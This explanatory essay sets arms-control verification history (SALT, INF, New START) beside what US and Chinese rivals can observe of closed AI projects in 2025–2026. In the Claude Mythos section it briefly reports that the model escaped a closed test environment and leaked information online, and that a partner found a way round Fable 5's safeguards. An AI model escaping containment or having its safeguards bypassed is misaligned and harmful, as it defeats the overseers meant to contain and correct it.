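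Before the SALT II treaty of 1979, the Soviet Union would not state its own launcher numbers in arms talks, so American negotiators supplied the figures for both sides. In the treaty, which the US Senate never approved, the two governments agreed on a data base that listed 1,398 Soviet and 1,054 American launchers for intercontinental missiles. American analysts learned little from the Soviet figures, because they had already counted the silos in satellite images. But the figures gave both sides a common starting point, which made later changes easier to challenge.

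The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. The two countries listed every missile they had to destroy and its location, and inspectors watched as they destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Some American estimates of how many SS-20s, the main Soviet missile, existed had been well above the number Moscow declared, and critics in the Senate suspected Moscow of hiding the rest. Under START, signed in 1991, both countries also declared their long-range forces, each with just over 10,000 warheads. START assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so these totals were not actual counts.

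### One cycle of New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Because it counted the warheads actually on each missile, satellites alone could not verify it. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) describes the treaty's verification system, which is easiest to understand by following a single missile.

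Twice a year Russia gave the United States the numbers, types and locations of its strategic weapons. Each missile had its own identifying number. If Russia moved one from its base to a repair plant, it notified the United States, and American analysts could check the notice against satellite photographs. The treaty barred each country from blocking the other's satellites.

Each country could also carry out 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. As the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains, inspectors chose one missile and checked that it carried the declared number of warheads. Covers over the warheads let inspectors count them without seeing their design. The results helped American analysts judge whether to trust the next Russian declaration.

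A declaration, unlike a photograph, is a claim that can turn out to be false. If an analyst photographs ten missiles, she knows that the rival has at least ten. If the rival has declared exactly ten and she later finds an eleventh, she has caught it in a lie. Without the declaration, she would only have raised her count by one.

Inspectors do not have to check everything to make lying risky. If a state secretly adds a warhead to one in five of its missiles, inspectors who check ten missiles a year at random have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one altered missile (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the state cheats on only one missile in twenty, the chance is 40 per cent in the first year and 92 per cent over five years. In September 2022 Russia declared 540 deployed missiles and bombers, so an extra warhead on one in twenty would have meant about 27 more warheads. Inspectors might well have missed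 this at first, but so few warheads would hardly have changed the military balance.

Both countries used the system heavily. In the first year, each carried out all 18 of its inspections, and they exchanged 1,800 notifications, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By February 2023, the totals were 328 inspections and 25,449 notifications. About three years earlier, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* had reported the same 328 inspections but only 19,852 notifications. The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of Covid and never restarted them, but they kept exchanging notifications.

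### Suspension and expiry

In August 2022, six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States asked to resume New START inspections. Russia declared all its sites exempt and complained that American visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out. American officials replied that the Russian inspectors had visas and could fly to the United States. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* also describes an older dispute about American submarine launchers and B-52 bombers. The United States said it had converted them so they no longer counted under the treaty, and that Russia was free to examine them.

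On 21 February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said it was absurd for Americans to ask to inspect Russian bases when, he claimed, the West had helped Ukraine attack some of them with drones. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits but stopped sending data and most notifications. The United States withheld its own detailed data in return, though it published its totals that May. *New START data as of March 2023* (2023) lists 1,419 warheads for the United States and "Not provided" for Russia.

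Russia's last two declarations give an idea of the information the Americans had lost. Between March and September 2022, the number of warheads Russia declared rose from 1,474 to 1,549, while the number of deployed missiles and bombers rose only from 526 to 540. Satellites might have shown a submarine or a few silos returning to service, but not how many warheads their missiles carried.

After that, American officials had to estimate the number. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a cautious assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number during portions of 2024". Losing the data made the Americans less certain but did not immediately inflate their estimate, probably because the last declaration was recent and they could still count launchers by satellite. Both advantages will matter less as Russia's arsenal changes.

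In September 2025 Russia offered to keep New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not reply formally before the deadline. On the day the treaty expired, he called for a new, "modernized" one. *New START missile treaty expires* (Aris, 2026) reported the Russian Foreign Ministry's statement that both countries were now free to decide their next steps. That month the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next* (2026) said there were no active negotiations, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cited reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking. The Council also thought both seemed poised to deploy more weapons.

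While the treaty held, an American planner could treat 1,550 Russian warheads as a rough ceiling. Now the ceiling is the number that Russian missiles can carry, and a planner who assumes the worst case will use that higher number. Russian planners have the same problem, because the United States has more launchers and can also add warheads to its missiles. There is still little public evidence of how far either country has changed its plans. Any American increase would also be partly a response to China, whose growing arsenal worried US officials well before the treaty expired.

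### Enough openness, but not too much

Russia's complaint about its bases is an example of the transparency-security trade-off. Access that proves a state is keeping an agreement also reveals things an enemy can use. Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

In the model, state B might build a new weapon, and state A wants to prevent this. In each round, A either acts against B or offers to settle their disputes on certain terms. Acting could mean an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to let in A's monitors and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to try to build the weapon. Each attempt uses some of B's resources and may fail. A sometimes notices a failed attempt, and is more likely to if B has let in monitors.

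Without an agreement, B tries to arm. A then fights, arms in response or puts up with it, and in each case the two waste resources they could have shared. Under an arms control deal, B does not arm and A offers it better terms in return. B will keep the deal only if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain. Leaving out the discount for future rounds, the condition is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

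Here λ is the chance that an attempt to build the weapon succeeds, and τ is the chance that A notices a failed attempt. S is the value the deal saves, and k is the cost of an attempt. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished B. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain.

Suppose the disputed matters are worth 100. A fight now would give A 60 and B 30 and destroy the other 10, so S is 10. With the new weapon, B could get 70 from a fight, so G is 40. If each attempt costs 1 and has a one-in-ten chance of success, B expects to gain 3 by cheating. The deal holds if A would notice at least 22 per cent of failed attempts. If the weapon would raise B's share to 90, A would have to notice 44 per cent.

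Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If A can meet it with its own satellites and spies, the two states can make a "closed deal", with no inspections. Otherwise B has to open itself to monitoring, and the deal must also meet a security requirement. Inspectors looking for a banned weapon may learn where B's leaders sleep or which of its other weapons work, which A could use in an attack.

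In the example, B could get about 33 by shutting out the inspectors and starting to build the weapon, so it will not accept less than that from a deal. This leaves at most 67 for A. If the inspectors learn enough for A to get more than 67 from a fight, A will do better by fighting than by keeping the deal. B can foresee this, so it will not let them in. When A needs more monitoring to be reassured than B can safely allow, no deal is possible, although both states would be better off with one.

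In the model, the two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, however tempting the weapon was. Without a deal, B stays closed even though A knows it is arming, because openness would weaken B in a fight. Secrecy can therefore have a purpose other than hiding a weapons programme, which makes it poor evidence of what a rival is building.

The model leaves out much of the uncertainty in a real race. At any given moment, A does not know whether B is trying to build the weapon, but both states know how strong the other is and how much the weapon would help. American analysts during the missile gap did not know these things.

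### Evidence from Iraq and the interwar years

Coe and Vaynman first test the theory on Iraq, where Saddam Hussein feared that weapons inspectors would help his enemies kill him. Almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed were at his palaces or sites connected with his security service. A search thorough enough to settle the question was physically possible, since American teams searched the whole country after the 2003 invasion. But Saddam could not have allowed such a search while the United States was trying to overthrow him.

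Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, but they agreed no such limits on armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about any new one. Armies and air forces were hard to monitor because conscription could expand an army quickly and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers.

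Allied inspectors had monitored Germany's land and air forces after the First World War, so governments knew that such inspections could work. But Britain did not want inspectors at home because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Inspections would have shown France that Britain could not keep its promise to defend it against Germany. American officials similarly feared that Japan would learn how weak the defences of the Philippines were.

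The theory explains why the naval treaties were possible, but not why they ended. Japan and Germany abandoned them in the 1930s after political changes at home, even though battleships had not become harder to count.

### The superpower treaties

SALT I fits the theory less well than Coe and Vaynman suggest. They compare it with a 1964 American proposal to freeze both sides' missiles and bombers, which would have needed inspections. The Soviet Union refused inspections, and American officials privately disliked them too, because Soviet inspectors might have learned about American warheads. Coe and Vaynman say spy satellites had made an agreement possible by 1972. But in 1961, three years before the proposed freeze, American analysts had already used satellite photographs to correct their estimates of the missile gap.

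Satellites improved after 1964, and negotiators switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, which satellites could count. But the Soviet Union had another reason to reject the 1964 freeze. The freeze would have left it with far fewer missiles than the United States, a gap it had closed by 1972.

The INF Treaty is better evidence, because the negotiators changed the inspections to reduce the danger to each side's secrets. In the early 1980s the United States had asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials then began to worry that this would let Soviet inspectors into American factories, perhaps even a breakfast cereal plant. The inspections also threatened Soviet secrets. The treaty would ban the SS-20 missile but allow the SS-25, which came from the same factory and had an identical first stage. Inspectors who opened every missile canister to look for SS-20s would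 have learned how the SS-25 worked.

American engineers solved this with a scanner at the factory gate. It measured the second stage of each missile, which was enough to tell the two types apart but revealed little else. Soviet leaders were also changing their minds about inspections. In August 1986, when the Politburo discussed inspections of Soviet forces in Europe, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning how weak and disorganised the troops were. The politicians overruled him because they thought inspections would embarrass the army without endangering the country.

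This evidence also fits a political explanation. Coe and Vaynman rely mainly on officials' statements to judge how dangerous inspections were, and leaders who want a treaty have reason to call its inspections harmless. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted a treaty and at one point offered more access than the United States would accept. The scanner probably made an agreement easier, but it might not have been enough under an earlier Soviet leader.

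New START fit the theory well while it was working, because inspectors could count warheads under covers without learning much else. The theory also partly explains the suspension, since information about Russian bases became more dangerous once Ukraine was attacking them. But it doesn't explain well why Russia also refused to meet in the treaty's joint commission, since a meeting reveals very little to an attacker. Russia also stopped sending routine notifications, and it was probably also using the treaty to pressure the United States over Ukraine.

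The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the hardest case for the theory that states will agree to a ban without inspections only if they can detect cheating by themselves. Governments agreed to this ban although they could not detect cheating, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous programme after signing. A defender of the theory could argue that the treaty was not a real deal because one side never meant to keep it. In 1991 the United States knew about the Soviet programme but still opposed stronger monitoring, mainly to protect its own research on defences against biological weapons.

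### When civilian and military technology look alike

In 2023 Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the theory to explain why some technologies are easier to control than others. They consider how easily an observer can tell a technology's military version from its civilian one, and how widely armies and the civilian economy use it. If the two versions look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to catch cheating. If the technology is used almost everywhere, a close inspection reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

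They applied this to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them. The table gives examples of each combination.

| | Easy to tell military from civilian | Hard to tell military from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Intercontinental missiles since about 1970: several treaties | Nuclear materials: treaties with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: treaties with no inspections or restricted ones | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since the 1970s: almost no limits |

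Nuclear technology shows that states can control a technology even when its civilian and military uses look alike. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside. But they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspections under the proposed Non-Proliferation Treaty would help the Soviet Union steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections could convince the Soviets that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

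Three attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and the Soviet Union wanted any ban to cover the American space shuttle. The United States said the shuttle was not a weapon but could not find a way to prove it. By then both countries' armed forces relied on satellites for many other purposes, so close inspection would have exposed much more than anti-satellite weapons. Hostility between the superpowers cannot fully explain the failures, because they signed the INF Treaty in the same period.

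Vaynman and Volpe used their own judgement to rate each technology as high or low on the two scales. A technology can also move between categories. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. A decade later the missiles were in silos, and American analysts could easily tell them apart from space rockets.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join cyber weapons among the technologies that are hardest to control by agreement, which would make it difficult to monitor AI training without exposing other secrets. They suggest that governments may do better to agree on how they use such technology than on who may have it, although governments would then discover a violation only after the damage was done.

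## What rivals can observe of a closed AI project

No treaty requires the United States or China to declare its AI systems, so each has to judge the other's from outside. Satellite images can show the buildings that house the computers used to train the best models. But rivals can't see how capable an unreleased model is until someone publishes, leaks or steals that information.

### Data centres and their power supply

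In November 2026 the largest AI data centre on public record was Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana. It had about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was second with about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was third with about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

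Epoch AI, a research group, estimates these figures from satellite pictures, permits and company statements. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and work back to the electrical power of the computers inside. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Backup diesel generators need air-quality permits, which American local authorities often put online.

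Rivals can spot the largest data centers early, because free satellite pictures show the land being cleared a little under two years before the computers are working. But the pictures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, so a year-old figure for the largest site would now be too low by a factor of about three.

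Epoch thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time, but it has made larger errors. Because it mistook one type of cooling equipment for another, it first estimated Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

Rivals can misjudge a site's computing capacity even when they know how much power it has. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts, 18 per cent as much power as Colossus 2, but only 7 per cent of its computing capacity because Huawei's chips do less with each megawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Rivals also can't tell from a site's capacity how hard its computers are working, or on what. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI rent computers from Amazon, Oracle and others, often on secret terms, and one building may train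 a new model while it also answers customers' questions. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, contrast AI with nuclear technology, whose observable infrastructure occupies a narrow niche. AI's infrastructure is also observable, but it serves almost everybody.

Public data on AI sites is also incomplete and uneven. On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its list covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Globaia's *The Build-out* points out that only three of the 86 sites Epoch tracked were in China, and that this reflects what open sources can verify, not where companies are building. Chinese analysts can therefore learn more from public records about American sites than Americans can about Chinese ones. Governments have better satellites but keep their counts secret.

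### Chip purchases

An analyst who cannot find every data centre can still estimate the upper limit of a country's computing power by counting the chips it could have bought or made. That limit looks low for Chinese-made chips. Huawei, China's main producer, depends on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

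A Chinese project could be using computers that no outsider has located, but the number of chips in existence limits how many it could be using. This limit gives rivals a reason not to assume the worst, because it rules out some of the most alarming possibilities.

Imports can quickly raise the ceiling on computing power, though. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Council argues for keeping export controls, which this estimate supports. Epoch assumes that chips take about three months to go from sale to use, so sales figures give rivals about that much notice of an increase.

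Chip counts tend to overstate China's computing power because they usually rely on advertised performance. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips when they can get them. Some Chinese firms say they manage without Western chips. Meituan, a delivery company, claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* uses a leaked transcript from DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, to examine whether that claim is plausible. Outsiders often have to test one unconfirmed account against another in this way.

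### Why counting computers is weaker than counting silos

American analysts could eventually count Soviet missile launchers under construction to within 2 or 3 per cent. The Soviets could improve their missiles without changing the count, but each missile could lift only so much, so the number of silos still limited the number of warheads.

Knowing how many computers a project has does not give rivals a comparable limit on its capability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three inputs to progress, which are computing power (or "compute"), algorithms and data. Only the first is visible from outside. When a laboratory finds a better training method or cleans up its data, it can produce a better model with its existing chips, just as if it had bought more of them. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.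 GPT-5 was clearly the better model, so an analyst who ranked the two by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

A rival's computing power is still good evidence of whether it can compete for first place, but it is poor evidence of how good its next model will be. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attributed 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models to the amount of computing used to train them. But they also found that a single company can train two models that differ more than 40-fold in compute efficiency. The study does not cover GPT-5 or later models.

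Nobody can directly measure algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this difficulty to that of measuring productivity, which economists estimate as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The paper notes that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress the same way, as the improvement left over after accounting for computing power.

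Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published such an estimate in December 2025. They first combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, on which GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is how much capability rises with computing, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k they compared large and small models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because each generation shared the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

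The range around that figure runs from 1 to 50, mainly because k is uncertain. k was 0.20 for the second Llama generation and 0.12 for the third, and each value comes from only four models. If computing matters less, methods must have improved faster to explain the same progress.

Suppose American analysts know exactly which chips a Chinese laboratory owns, and that it gets no more. Its best model starts out equal to the best in the world. The leading models elsewhere improve by 0.55 units a year, the trend Ho and colleagues found, partly because their makers keep adding chips. The same study suggests that with a fixed amount of computing, better methods alone would add between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year.

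| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given capability | 1× | 6× | 50× |
| Laboratory's gain in one year, in capability units | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| How far behind the leaders after one year | 10 months | 5½ months | 1 month |
| How far behind after two years | 20 months | 11 months | 2 months |

After two years the laboratory could be far behind or almost level, even though the analysts have known exactly what hardware it has. Better satellite pictures would hardly help, because with k at 0.168, an error of a factor of 1.4 in the hardware shifts the estimate by only about 0.06 units, or five weeks of progress at the leaders' pace. A planner who prepares for the worst will use the right-hand column and assume that the laboratory has almost kept up, so its lack of new chips will reassure him very little.

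Later work has not settled the rate of algorithmic progress. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Anson Ho found that the error bars on published estimates ran from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess was 10, with an 80 per cent chance that it was between 2 and 50. He thinks better data may account for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times a year for matching a capability that someone else has already reached, which is the more relevant figure for a rival.

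The right-hand column is somewhat doubtful for a laboratory that cannot add chips. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold improvement at small scales, and found that much of the rest appears only when developers also use far more computing. A laboratory that cannot expand would miss some of those gains. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large computers because they had large computers. A laboratory short of chips would look for other methods, and a foreign analyst who assumed that it worked like an American laboratory would underestimate it.

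Compute may also become a weaker guide over time. The computer scientist Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event" but says it is not a permanent stand-in for capability. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can gain abilities when their owner lets them run for longer. Schemes to monitor large computing clusters face the same problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that as training gets cheaper, a dangerous model might eventually need only a small, unmonitored cluster.

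### Released models and their scores

A released model is the best evidence of what a laboratory could do, because rivals can test it themselves on the day it comes out. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January 2026 and the time of its comparison. The gap depends on the test, and on cyber skills it was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

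Developers can also train a model to do well on popular tests without making it equally useful for other tasks, so scores may exaggerate its general ability. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better at coding than their overall capability predicted and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite. A government worried about cyber attacks could therefore underestimate the threat from a model that is good at coding if it looked only at the overall score.

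A laboratory's released models can make it look weaker than it is, because it may not release its best ones. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their largest models private and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate them. That would save money and stop competitors from copying the originals. Developers also gave several models, most famously Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations in the first five months of 2026, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*.

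### Statements, hiring and publications

Company statements are most useful when outsiders can compare them with something visible. Epoch had six estimates of the power capacity of each building at the Abilene site, some from company reports and others from its own calculations based on cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. A false claim about the site's size would have been hard to sustain. Outsiders have more difficulty checking a company's claim that its next model is a breakthrough, at least until the model comes out.

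Hiring can reveal a change of direction before any product exists. If a laboratory that has always rented its computers starts to recruit chip designers, it probably wants its own chips. But recruitment shows only what managers hope to do, and chips take years to design. Daley expects analysts to learn more by combining such clues. Job adverts, published papers, power use and deliveries of parts could together reveal when a laboratory plans to train its next model, even if each shows little alone.

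Rivals can learn about a project's methods from its published papers, but not from its data centres or test scores. These papers are often published late. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some strategically important AI papers for six months.

A fall in publications might be a clue, as it was for Flyorov in 1942, but it is a weaker one in AI because ordinary commercial rivalry explains most of it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware and training method, citing both competition and safety. If every leading laboratory stops describing its methods, rivals cannot tell from this which of them has made a discovery. It would be a stronger clue if one laboratory stopped publishing on a single subject while its competitors continued, particularly if its specialists in that subject still worked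 there.

### Espionage

Spies and hackers can obtain information that satellites cannot, including methods and unreleased models. In 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and the company had not told the public about the breach. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about Google's AI chips and data-centre software.

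These cases came to light, so they are poor evidence of how much governments have stolen. The public learns of a theft a year or more later, if at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in an essay for the AI Futures Project that he expects the Chinese government to find out about any secret American AGI project even if American voters do not. His main evidence is the Manhattan Project, and one precedent cannot show how well today's laboratories keep their secrets.

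Stolen information can also mislead. A stolen file may describe an abandoned idea or an old model. Beria feared that his British reports were a trap. Fuchs accurately described an American hydrogen bomb design that did not work, and his account led Soviet physicists to pursue it. Likewise, a Chinese analyst who read an American laboratory's internal forecast would learn what its staff believe, which may be wrong.

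### Unreleased models

OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), staff at Anthropic and OpenAI probably worked with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before the public could. Kokotajlo's informed guess is that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before its owner announces it. Nobody has published a systematic record of the delay.

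If the guess of three to nine months is right, companies' unreleased models are ahead of their released ones by about as much as the best released models differ from one another. At 0.55 units of progress a year, three to nine months amount to 0.14 to 0.41 units. In late 2025 the ten best released models were all within about 0.2 units of one another. The public ranking of companies could therefore differ from the true one simply because some release their models sooner.

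Unreleased progress also affects comparisons between countries. A four-month lead in released models would mean an actual lead of seven to thirteen months if the leaders were holding back three to nine months of progress and their followers none. If both were holding back the same amount, the actual lead would still be four months. Outsiders do not know which case is closer to the truth.

The gap between what a company has and what rivals can see may widen when models become good at AI research, because an owner could gain more by using such a model than by selling it. Of the 20 interviewed researchers who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. One called internal-only use "a big risk factor, because there's just less information". Others gave reasons why companies might not keep such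 models secret, which were that they would give up revenue, their staff might leak, and the industry tends to boast.

OpenAI gave outsiders an unusual look at an unreleased model on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts the model had produced. In September, it had credited the same model with a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Outsiders could check these proofs without access to the model, but a mathematician still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the claim. According to The Next Web, OpenAI acknowledged that results without such proofs could contain errors.

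The checked proofs set a minimum for what the model can do. Rivals cannot tell from them how many attempts failed, how much computing the successes took, or whether the model is equally good at writing software or finding security flaws. Sputnik's radio signal similarly proved that the Soviet Union had a large rocket, but not how many it had. OpenAI also chose what to publish and when, and it benefits if investors are impressed. Still, any rival who had judged the company by its products now had good evidence that they had underestimated it, at least in mathematics. A rival inclined to assume the worst would assume they had underestimated it in everything else too.

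Some laws may reveal more of this, though not necessarily to rivals. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) set out what developers should report about the abilities, uses, safeguards and oversight of their internal models. They expect some of this information to appear in public documents and some in the private reports that new rules in California, New York and the European Union require. The Chinese government, for example, would learn nothing from a private report to a Californian regulator.

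### How much AI speeds up AI research

Rivals most need to know whether a laboratory's own models are speeding up its research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls internal use "upstream" of the products outsiders see, because it determines which products appear later and when.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had rated the work. Outsiders cannot check the figure because they cannot see the tasks, rate them again or judge how much help the supervisors gave.

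Even if the figure is accurate, it does not measure how much faster the research is going. If people would otherwise have done the 26 per cent, Claude finishes it instantly, and the rest takes as long as before, the company would work about 35 per cent faster (1 ÷ 0.74). The gain would be larger if Claude also helps with work that people lead, and smaller if it mostly does extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. A rival could therefore interpret the same figure as a sign of a modest convenience or of the start of a runaway lead.

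Independent measures are cruder but easier to check. Epoch found that contributors to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. Epoch calls this a sign of help from AI, although Codex is one product and faster programming does not always mean faster research.

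METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, ran a more direct test using a public contest in which entrants train a small language model as quickly as possible. It asked at what budget human researchers become better value than AI agents. After more than $10,000 of preliminary runs, it put that budget between $0 and $3,000, so the agents were better value only on small budgets, if at all. A laboratory's unreleased models might do better. METR finds credible many of the claims that AI has begun to speed up algorithmic progress, but says it is hard to tell by how much.

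A rival could also watch for a sudden change in how fast released models improve. Ho and colleagues tested this with simulated data, and their method usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations in which nothing had changed. If analysts thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the pace had doubled, an alarm should raise that chance only to about 23 per cent, even if the method detected every real doubling. The method also needs test scores, so if the faster laboratory kept its new models to itself, the two or three months would start only when it released one.

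## How Beijing and Washington read each other's AI in 2025 and 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws to sell to the public. Chinese analysts could not test it, but five months later China's minister of state security named it as a risk to the country's infrastructure. American officials could examine Chinese models more easily, since most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best ones. Americans still disagreed about whether China was half a year behind or had already caught up.

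### Claude Mythos, April to September 2026

According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic announced that the model had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a software library for audio and video. It also said the model had escaped from a closed test environment and leaked information to the internet. Anthropic shared a limited version with Apple, Google, Microsoft and others for defensive security work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. None of the eleven partners that ChinaTalk lists is Chinese.

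The first Chinese commentators were journalists and bloggers, not officials, and few doubted Anthropic's claims. One writer defended the decision not to release the model. Another, at the business outlet Founder Park, joked that Anthropic could now collect protection money. He also predicted that once companies stop selling their best models, laboratories that are behind will struggle even to find out how those models work. The blog Cyber Zen Heart observed that Anthropic was withholding its strongest model while telling everyone exactly how strong it was.

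In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against cyber attacks. Days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Washington had never before used export controls to halt a commercial model already in wide public use. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said publicly that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix the flaw. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon.

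A second explanation appeared the next day. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gotten into Mythos. His source was one unnamed person, and he could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the subject. Nolan retold the story a day later but said the group had used the bypass that Amazon discovered, which is a different claim. No one has publicly confirmed either version.

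The government soon lifted the restrictions, but foreign politicians had noticed how quickly it could impose them. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau, who called the episode a "wake-up call", shared the Chinese complaint about dependence on American AI.

In July, *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) relayed a Reuters report, again from unnamed sources, that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss restricting access to the country's best models. The officials were also considering national security charges against people who leak or steal AI technology. These measures resemble American policy, but China had started to tighten control before Mythos was publicly known. In January its commerce ministry began investigating Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus, and in April regulators stopped the deal.

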